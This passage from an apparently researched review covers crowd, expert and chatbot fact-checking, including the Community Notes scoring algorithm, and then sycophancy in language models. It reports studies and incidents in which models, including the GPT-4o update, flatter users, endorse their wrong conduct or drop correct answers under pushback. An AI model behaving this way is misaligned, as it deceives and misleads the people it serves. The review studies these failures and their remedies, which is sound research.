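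The study treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct. A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds of random or politically balanced lay people stayed below 63%, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Two machine-learning methods for combining the lay answers reached 68%, close to the professionals' 69.4% on the same articles.

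The team gives three likely reasons for the different results. All their articles came from low-quality sources, whereas Facebook's included mainstream ones, which lay people seem to judge better. Their participants read whole articles instead of headlines and opening sentences. Their articles were also new, while many of Facebook's were months or years old, and the truth about those was already well established.

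The test with new articles is more realistic for a platform, because false stories do much of their damage in the first few days. Shared mistakes also seem most likely in this test, because few people have independent knowledge of a new story, and they may all rely on the same misleading article.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, is the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. An early version showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, but a coordinated group could get a note shown by voting together. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm that Twitter developed to replace this rule.

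The algorithm first discards notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes. It counts a favourable rating as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0, and then models each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + (f_rater × f_note)

- μ is the general average, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful.
- i_rater is the rater term, which is higher for more lenient raters.
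- i_note is the note term, the approval that remains once the rest of the formula has explained what it can.
- f_rater and f_note are viewpoint factors. Their product is positive when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's and negative when they clash.

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, with no direct information about their politics. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the inferred viewpoints closely follow political ideology.

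The algorithm fits values that bring its predictions close to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as large for the note term as for the viewpoint factors, so the algorithm attributes as much approval as it can to shared viewpoints before attributing any to the note's helpfulness.

A note with a term of at least 0.40 counts as helpful, and one at −0.08 or below counts as unhelpful. Notes in between need more ratings. The algorithm then removes raters whose early ratings matched these provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who have written too many poor notes, and repeats the calculation. X shows the notes that this second run classifies as helpful. These are the 2022 settings, and X has changed some details since.

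Suppose two notes each have ten ratings, eight of them favourable. The general average is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (so their rater terms are 0), and the algorithm has given raters on the left a viewpoint of −1 and raters on the right +1.

| | One-sided note | Two-sided note |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable ratings from the left | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Favourable ratings from the right | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
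| Share of favourable ratings | 80% | 80% |
| Viewpoint factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For the one-sided note, the predictions should be 1 for the left and 0 for the right. That gives two equations, 0.3 + i − f = 1 and 0.3 + i + f = 0, so i = 0.2 and f = −0.5. For the two-sided note, both groups average 0.8, so 0.3 + i = 0.8 and i = 0.5. The penalties barely change the values of i, which become 0.20 and 0.49.

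The penalties matter much more when only one side has rated a note. If ten people on the left all rated a note helpful and nobody on the right rated it, its note term would be only about 0.12, so X wouldn't show it.

Other platforms have adopted similar systems. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta started with X's algorithm and now combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus.

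### Does agreement across sides track truth?

Community Notes raters see a note before they judge it, so their ratings measure approval. They may also have seen other notes on the same post, so their judgments aren't independent in Condorcet's sense. Requiring approval from both sides makes it hard for a note to succeed by appealing to only one, but a false note can still succeed if both sides find it plausible.

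Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes change what people believe. In an April 2022 survey, people who saw posts with notes that the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim than people who saw the post alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But the researchers assumed that the posts were misleading and the notes were right. A persuasive but false note on an accurate post would also have reduced agreement.

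*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites some direct evidence of accuracy from a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. This is an excellent result, but volunteers writing about vaccines can draw on a great deal of published research, and they have much less to draw on when they write about an explosion that happened yesterday.

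Part of the crowd's accuracy may also come from experts. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) points out that note writers frequently cite professional fact-checkers. Meta now uses notes instead of outside fact-checking organisations, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. If this reduces fact-checkers' funding, note writers may lose some of their best sources.

We also can't use the accuracy of the notes X shows to estimate how many accurate notes it withholds. Only about 10% of notes appear on posts, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Many of the rest surely should stay hidden, but *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a simulation in which the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and small coordinated groups could influence which ones appeared. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm needs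 at least a few people on each side to agree. If nearly everyone on one side rejects a well-established fact, an accurate note about it may never appear.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured how often notes appear on posts that people doubt. Users of X often reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it is true. The researchers sampled such requests from January and February 2026, and their final sample covered 29,294 posts. Volunteers had written at least one note on 15.6% of these posts, but X was showing a note on only 3.3%.

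X showed notes on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true, so coverage was poor even where notes were more needed. When a note appeared, it was typically 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Delays can be longer on health topics, for which *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before it received a verdict.

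X's rules also prevent it from showing notes that confirm a post is true. Volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). Grok judged about half of the doubted posts to be true, so notes can't help with a large share of what users want to know.

Professional fact-checkers have limits as well. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 studies, found that community systems are faster and can handle more posts, but people generally trust professionals more. Neither did well on trust, scale and impact all at once.

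### When an AI writes the notes

AI systems have been able to propose notes on X since September 2025, but human volunteers still rate them. According to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, a single system, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed by June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time.

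The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note. Two versions of Grok, one of them trained on what people had previously found helpful, then research each post and draft notes. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After submission, another model tracks the ratings and deletes poorly rated notes.

Developers have therefore built approval into almost every stage, though it is approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The system does check some facts. Its writers can search the web, and one model compares screenshots of a post with the note's sources, so that a note can't claim a photograph is old unless a source contains the same photograph. But Miller and colleagues evaluate the system by its speed, its coverage and the ratings its notes receive, and don't test whether the notes are accurate.

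Among posts with a successful note, 42% had notes only from AI systems. Miller and colleagues infer that human writers saw no need to propose an alternative. That may be true of some posts, but for others, no human writer may have been available.

Li and Bakker, researchers at MIT, ran their own AI note writer for three months from November 2025. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave the AI notes better ratings on average. The advantage was about ten percentage points among raters in the centre and smaller on the right. Raters also more often described the AI notes as neutrally worded and well sourced.

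X showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%) than of the human ones (18.0%), but this isn't a fair comparison. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18).

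The ratings show that AI can write notes that people across the political spectrum find helpful. Neutral language and good sources are reasons to trust a note, but a model can learn a neutral tone without getting better at finding out what happened. As AI notes come to sound more reliable, raters can tell less about a note's accuracy from how it reads, and they have more need to open its links.

A wrong note can also do harm before raters reach a verdict. Columbia Journalism Review describes an incorrect draft note about a video of a "No Kings" protest. X's system never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it.

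### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Many users ask a chatbot to check a claim instead of waiting for a note. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Grok usually answers in about a minute, but in Wack and Warren's sample only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, so users often had no easy way to check them.

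*@Grok Is This True?* compares Grok's and Perplexity's verdicts on 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the study, with 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, according to Wack and Warren.

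The gap therefore shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, but more than half of that change came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with each other. A chatbot can match professionals in this sense when neither is very consistent. Grok-3 is also an old model, and newer ones may do better.

Two judges may agree about the facts more often than they choose the same label. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 language models had to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A model that answers "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" gets the label wrong, even though both labels mean that the claim is false.

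Agreement from a second chatbot provides some reassurance, but less than agreement from an independent source would. Wack and Warren gave Perplexity a sample of the posts Grok had judged. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Both chatbots search the web, so the same wrong article could mislead both.

Renault and colleagues found that people who ask Grok are more often Republicans and people who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats. Yet both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, as professional fact-checkers and lay crowds had done in earlier research. The simplest explanation is that those posts were less accurate on average. But the chatbots may have learned from the fact-checkers' published work, so their agreement is weaker evidence for this than independent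 judgments would be.

Unlike a panel, a chatbot that answers one person may also side with that person when they state a false claim as their own view.

### Should experts get more votes?

A platform could let both the crowd and experts vote, but give experts more weight. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, propose this for technical topics such as vaccination and climate change, especially where misconceptions are widespread. On the Tournesol website, volunteers compare videos and say which ones recommendation algorithms should promote. They can rate qualities such as reliability and entertainment separately, and the proposal is mainly to give experts more votes on reliability within their own fields.

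An extension of Condorcet's theorem shows how many votes an expert should get. If voters make independent mistakes and we know how often each is right, the most accurate rule gives each vote a weight of

log(p / (1 − p))

An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a lay person who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the expert's vote should count as much as about 5.4 lay votes. The expert can reverse a 15 to 10 split among 25 lay people, but not a 16 to 9 split.

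The weight is zero for someone who is right half the time and negative for someone who is right less often, so the best rule would count the second person's vote in reverse. No platform could reasonably do that, but the calculation shows why giving experts a few extra votes may not be enough on topics where misconceptions are common. For example, a handful of experts with five votes each can't outvote a thousand people who share the same mistake.

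In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. Hoang and colleagues asked contributors to report their degrees and areas of expertise, but were still working out how to turn this information into voting rights. General knowledge seems a poor substitute for subject expertise. In Godel and colleagues' experiment, choosing people with high political knowledge improved the crowd's performance only slightly. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, it didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26, although it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the agreement among professionals.

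Community Notes instead gives influence to raters with a good record, but it judges that record by how well their ratings agree with the system's own verdicts. Someone who correctly rejects notes that most people wrongly accept will look unreliable, and the algorithm may stop counting their ratings. It would be better to judge raters on claims that have since clearly turned out to be true or false.

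Giving experts extra votes might also slightly reduce public acceptance of a platform, since people consider a well-designed lay jury nearly as legitimate as an expert panel. The platform could avoid some of the resentment by giving experts extra votes only on whether a claim is true, and keeping everyone's votes equal on whether a note is clear or a post needs one.

### Waiting for the evidence

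Both crowd experiments scored the crowd against the fact-checkers' verdicts, so the crowd's score fell when it was right and the fact-checkers were wrong. The comparisons between chatbots and professionals have the same problem. To find out who is right when they disagree, researchers need claims that independent evidence later settles, such as a disputed death toll that a coroner confirms, or a video whose original recording turns up.

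Researchers could collect claims within a day or two after they appear and decide in advance what evidence would settle each one. A politically balanced crowd, professional fact-checkers, specialists in the subject and several chatbots would then judge every claim separately. The researchers would also keep every proposed Community Note, including the ones X never displayed. When the evidence arrived, someone who hadn't seen any of the verdicts would decide what it showed.

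The sample should include many claims that turn out to be true. Wack and Warren calculate that only about 8% of professional fact-checks reach a verdict of "true", so a judge who calls everything false would do well on a typical collection of them. The same judge might be wrong half the time on the posts that users doubt.

The most informative claims would be those on which the crowd and the fact-checkers disagreed. If the fact-checkers were right on 80 out of 100 of these, developers should train models on fact-checkers' verdicts. If they were right on only 50, the crowd would be just as accurate, and cheaper. In the study by Godel and colleagues, crowds disagreed with fact-checkers on more than 37% of the articles, so about 270 claims should produce 100 disagreements.

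Researchers could test Community Notes in a similar way, by counting how many of the notes that one side blocked were accurate. If many were, requiring agreement across sides would be suppressing true information, but if most were wrong or misleading, the requirement would be working as intended.

Some disputes would remain, because later evidence can establish a death toll but can't settle whether a post that quotes the toll correctly leaves out important context. Such disputes are common. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of the notes X showed on posts Grok had judged true didn't dispute the main claim, but objected to things like framing, missing context or outdated details.

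## Sycophancy: does training for agreement teach flattery?

A Community Note has to satisfy raters who usually disagree with one another, while a chatbot has to satisfy one user at a time, who has often just told it what they think. If developers train the chatbot on users' ratings, agreeing with each user looks like an easy way to score well. Researchers disagree about how much of chatbots' flattery comes from this training. Developers need to know, because each cause calls for a different remedy.

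### How training magnifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues start from a standard result about training a model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from the original. If the training works perfectly, the chance that the trained model gives a particular answer is proportional to

(original chance) × e^(reward / penalty)

The penalty is a number that developers choose. The lower it is, the further the model can move towards high-reward answers.

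Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model is equally likely to agree or to correct them. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. In the standard reward model, the agreeing answer's reward is then higher by

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

With a penalty of 0.1, the trained model agrees e^(0.20 / 0.1) ≈ 7.4 times as often as it corrects, so it agrees about 88% of the time (7.4 / 8.4).

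| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Model agrees, penalty 1 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 45% | 45% | 12% | 2% |

In the first row, raters preferred the correction in 45% of comparisons, but after training with a penalty of 0.1, users would receive it only 12% of the time. The last row shows that training magnifies a preference for correction just as strongly, so the method has no built-in bias towards flattery. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed with the false belief. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same 55% preference for agreement and a penalty of 0.1 would raise that to about 7%.

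Real models can agree or disagree in many ways, each with its own reward. Shapira and colleagues show that training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(reward / penalty) than corrections do. When the penalty is large, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but when it is small, a few exceptional answers can decide the result. Suppose a model agrees half the time before training and every correction has a reward of 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of −0.1, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, has a reward of 0.5. Agreeing answers then average −0.04, and with a penalty of 1 the model agrees slightly less than before. With a penalty of 0.1, it agrees 94% of the time, nearly always with the charming answer.

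Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken suggestion or a challenge from the user to factual questions. They had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and the increase was larger when there were more answers to pick from. On the other prompts, the same procedure made sycophancy rarer.

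These reward models favoured correction most of the time, so training on them would help on most questions but do harm on a large minority. The model was instructed to agree or to correct when it wrote these answers, and answers written without those instructions might score differently.

### Evidence that people reward agreement

The formula shows what happens to a preference for agreement, but not whether people have one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts early evidence that they do, which Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. The researchers found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, then examined existing preference data. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, even when the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

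On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its longer account, OpenAI explains that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals, changed memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

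OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. The company had used approval both to train the model and to check the training, and a trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that it flatters them too much.

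This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, directly tested whether people like being told they are right. They first showed that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

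The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

| Effect of the endorsing reply, compared with the critical one | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
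|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the source of those replies more and were more inclined to return to it. Their judgments of the dispute did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

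A developer who trained on these ratings would reward replies that left people less willing to apologise. However, the experiments compared outright endorsement with outright disapproval, and a tactful reply that discussed both sides might have pleased people just as much as endorsement did. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people may have been right to become surer of themselves.

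Cheng and colleagues identified flattery by comparing the chatbots' responses to the Reddit posts with the forum's verdict, so their standard was the independent judgment of a population.

### How strong is the preference?

If people generally prefer agreement, preference datasets should show it, especially when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta checked three such datasets. An AI grader labelled each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types, and scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The researchers then calculated how often the preferred answer was more validating than the other answer, and subtracted how often it was less validating.

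| Gap in favour of the more validating answer | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall gaps are small, and part of each comes from claims the user was right about, where the more validating answer is often the more accurate one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

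That conclusion is fair, but small gaps can still matter a great deal after training. The two answers were equally validating in many comparisons, but when they differed, people chose the more validating one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52.5% in Community Alignment. The worked example above needed only 55%. By the same formula, 52.5% becomes 73% after training with a penalty of 0.1. This calculation is crude, because it assumes the answers differ in nothing else and ignores whether agreement was warranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train models on these labels, so they couldn't check what a model would learn.

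The row for invalid moral claims is the most worrying, and it differs greatly between datasets. The preference for validating a bad moral claim was strongest in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own requests. In HH-RLHF, paid workers imagine being the user, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

Shapira and colleagues predict more sycophancy from models trained on people's ratings of answers to their own questions than from models trained on ratings by other people, though they haven't tested this. They suggest that raters may favour an agreeing answer out of kindness or because they share the user's mistaken belief, and people rating answers to their own questions are especially likely to share it. The table fits this prediction, but the three datasets also differ in their topics, answers and instructions to raters.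 An AI grader decided which moral claims were invalid, and people might reasonably dispute some of its verdicts.

Developers can also teach flattery without user feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used Claude Opus to write grading instructions that had an LLM judge reward qualities such as supportiveness. For "social harmony", the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model under 20 such sets of instructions and 20 that rewarded the opposite qualities.

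After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the instructions that favoured these qualities and 36.9% under their opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to produce it. Among twenty qualities picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

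### Flattery from neutral-looking data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, offer an explanation for sycophancy that doesn't depend on anyone preferring agreement. They studied OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. To measure sycophancy, they asked each version 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, pushed back with messages such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again", and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer.

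The 7-billion-parameter model switched 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For about half of the pairs, they assumed that a large model, Qwen3-32B, would write better answers than a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, and labelled the large model's answer as preferred without anyone comparing the two.

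The large model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one. When Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo on only these pairs, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

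The answers contained hardly any flattery. An AI judge found that 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time. A person checking the data would have concluded that it discouraged sycophancy. The researchers also used a method for tracing behaviour to individual examples, but removing up to 60,000 of the examples it identified made no real difference.

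This is strong evidence that preference training can increase sycophancy even when no rater has rewarded it. But the trained models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only factual questions followed by a challenge. The explanation also covers only how sycophancy can pass from one model to another, not how the large model became sycophantic in the first place. Its own developers may have trained it on preferences for agreement.

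A developer that removed every flattering answer from its training data could still end up with a sycophantic model, depending on which models wrote the remaining answers.

### Does the model need someone to please?

Itai Shapira, who co-wrote the analysis of amplification, has since helped develop a different explanation. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model that accepts a user's false claim treats it as it would any new information, but gives a bare assertion too much weight.

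Researchers gave four fairly recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic factual questions that the models could answer correctly, along with a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer. Sometimes the claim came from the user and sometimes from somebody else. The models followed false claims from every kind of source, but they followed a credible expert or reference work far more often than the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models usually went with the source.

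The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same influence in both cases. If the models had been agreeing to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user wouldn't see the answer.

This counts against the idea that models consider who is watching, at least on factual questions, but approval may still have played a part in their training. A model that learned to agree because raters rewarded it could keep agreeing even when there is nobody to please. The researchers also told the model in both versions that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have reduced the pressure to please.

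Models also followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found a similar pattern in seven small, older models, which agreed more with claims phrased as "I believe" than as "They believe". On average, those models agreed with a user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time. The rate hardly changed with whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor, so the claim's credibility does not explain the agreement, at least in these models.

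Moral judgments are harder to explain as a response to new information. Li and colleagues found that the seven models they tested withheld more than a quarter of their criticisms when the person being judged was the user. They also gave the models the same post from the same user, but added that the user had recently been feeling lonely, distressed, happy or something else. On average, mentioning loneliness raised the share of criticisms withheld by a further 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8.

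A model that was only weighing evidence should have ignored the user's loneliness, because it doesn't show whether they treated their sister fairly. The models could have been imitating the way people avoid criticising someone who is upset, and delaying criticism may sometimes be kind. When the posts expressed opinions, the models often stopped taking a position instead of agreeing. GPT-4o switched from disagreeing to giving no clear view 63 points more often when it was told that the user had been angry. An answer with no clear view can sound balanced even though it leaves out the criticism.

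The two sets of findings are compatible if "sycophancy" covers more than one behaviour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad looked for a mechanism linking false factual agreement to flattery about people's work or conduct, and found no consistent evidence of one. A model might accept a wrong date because it gives too much weight to what it has just read, but excuse a user's bad behaviour because people have rewarded excuses.

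### Which kind of agreement carries the risk

Suppose 20% of people wrongly believe that antibiotics cure colds, and one of them asks a chatbot to confirm it. A randomly chosen person rating the answer would have only a 20% chance of sharing that belief. If people prefer answers they believe, the user's ratings would train the model to confirm the mistake, while most ratings from randomly chosen people would train it to correct the mistake.

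If 80% of people believed that antibiotics cure colds, strangers would reward the mistake in their ratings too. A model trained to match the population would then repeat it to everyone, including people who doubted it. That could do a lot of harm, but it isn't flattery, because the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Developers could find the error by checking the model's answer once against medical evidence. It is harder to find an error that the model makes only with users who already believe it.

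So training a model to agree with a population risks copying common mistakes. Flattery becomes a risk when the reward depends on the approval of the person being served and the model has information about what that person thinks. With approval alone, a model can learn to be friendly or confident, but it can't tailor its verdict to each user's opinion. Neither can a moderation classifier that sees only the comment, but it could if a platform let each user's clicks adjust their own filter.

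Giving a model information about the user can make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages containing doubtful claims tailored to particular fictional users, then tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the added text alone didn't cause the increase.

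The models also agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for the most open-minded ones. The users were fictional and the researchers had designed the messages to invite agreement, so real rates may be much lower. The experiment also can't show whether preference training caused the effect, since developers had very probably used it on all 14 models. A model might respond to a profile this way because it gives too much weight to anything in its prompt.

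### Rewarding the right kind of agreement

A model that contradicts everyone is no better than a sycophantic one, so developers can't just train models to disagree more. They need to know whether the user was right.

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | Good answer | Sycophancy |
| Model disagrees | Unwarranted pushback | Good answer |

A test that contains only mistaken users gives a perfect score to a model that always disagrees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader does not count deserved agreement as sycophancy. It counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate fault, so a developer who looks only at the rate of inappropriate agreement could miss that fault.

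Training data need the same balance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) turned each trivia question into two examples. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrected it. In the other, the user suggested the right answer and the preferred reply agreed, so a model can't do well on both by always disagreeing.

Balance may not be enough, because models that resist bad claims also seem to resist good ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also accepted suggestions from a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Telling models to resist the user also made them less responsive to credible sources. When the researchers disabled 1,000 of a small model's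 billions of weights to reduce sycophancy, the model also accepted fewer valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, even when training aimed both to resist bad claims and to accept good ones.

The trade-off may partly depend on how researchers run the test. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that giving in and self-correction rise and fall together when a model has no room to finish reasoning, but not when it does. With enough room, self-correction becomes the larger effect. The paper recommends that tests report both and check whether challenges from users do more harm than good overall.

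That check is simple. If a model is right a proportion a of the time, abandons a right answer with probability c when challenged, and corrects a wrong one with probability k, then challenging every answer changes its accuracy by

(1 − a) × k − a × c

The same readiness to change answers when challenged does more damage as models improve, because they have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. If a model is right 80% of the time, gives up 10% of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, its accuracy rises by 2 points. If it is right 95% of the time and changes its answers at the same rates, its accuracy falls by 7 points. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls the harmful changes regressive sycophancy and the helpful ones progressive sycophancy, though it seems odd to call a justified correction sycophancy.

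Developers can also change who rates the answers and what they ask the raters. Using raters other than the user would remove the special influence of the user's own beliefs, but raters who can see the user's message may still reward a kind reply. A developer who wants to know whether a claim is true should ask raters about the claim before showing them any answer, and ask separately whether the reply was considerate.

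Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and checking the data for groups of claims on which people reward unwarranted agreement, so that developers can give those examples less weight. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* suggests giving user satisfaction less weight wherever it conflicts with a needed correction. If Blank and colleagues are right, developers should also compare the models that write the preferred and rejected answers and avoid pairing a sycophantic model with a much less sycophantic one.

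Another approach corrects the reward and leaves the ratings unchanged. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction, applied when the model agrees with a false claim, that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with a 55% preference, the deduction is 0.20, equal to the advantage that agreement had gained, and the model would still agree half the time, as it did originally. To apply the deduction, developers need to detect agreement reliably and know which claims are false, so for contested moral claims they would still have to decide whose judgment to use.

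Written rules against sycophancy don't solve the problem by themselves. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model based on choices an AI made under principles that discourage sycophancy. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because it listed its criteria separately, the researchers could see this and penalise sycophancy instead. The ratings then depended less on whether the user had approved or disapproved of the same content.

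Some remedies don't require retraining. A chatbot could leave out the user's profile when it checks a fact but still use it to choose the language or level of detail. Developers can also test for sycophancy before release and hold back any model that fails, however much trial users like it. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

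### Changing only the raters

The most direct test of whether users' approval teaches flattery would be to train several copies of one model, each on ratings from different people, but nobody seems to have done this. Researchers could use real questions in which users state their own views, some right and some wrong. A separate model should write all the answers, so that the preferred answers don't come from a more sycophantic source than the rejected ones.

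Each copy of the model would learn from a different set of choices between answers. The people who asked the questions would choose for the first copy, and strangers would choose for the second. Specialists would choose for the third, picking the answer that dealt correctly with the user's claim. The choices for the fourth would be random, to show what the training does when the ratings contain no information.

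The researchers would then show each copy false claims, valid corrections and accounts of bad behaviour, sometimes from the user and sometimes from a third party, with and without a profile of the user. They should repeat the experiment with different penalties and with models that have far more than 8 billion parameters, where sycophancy may arise differently.

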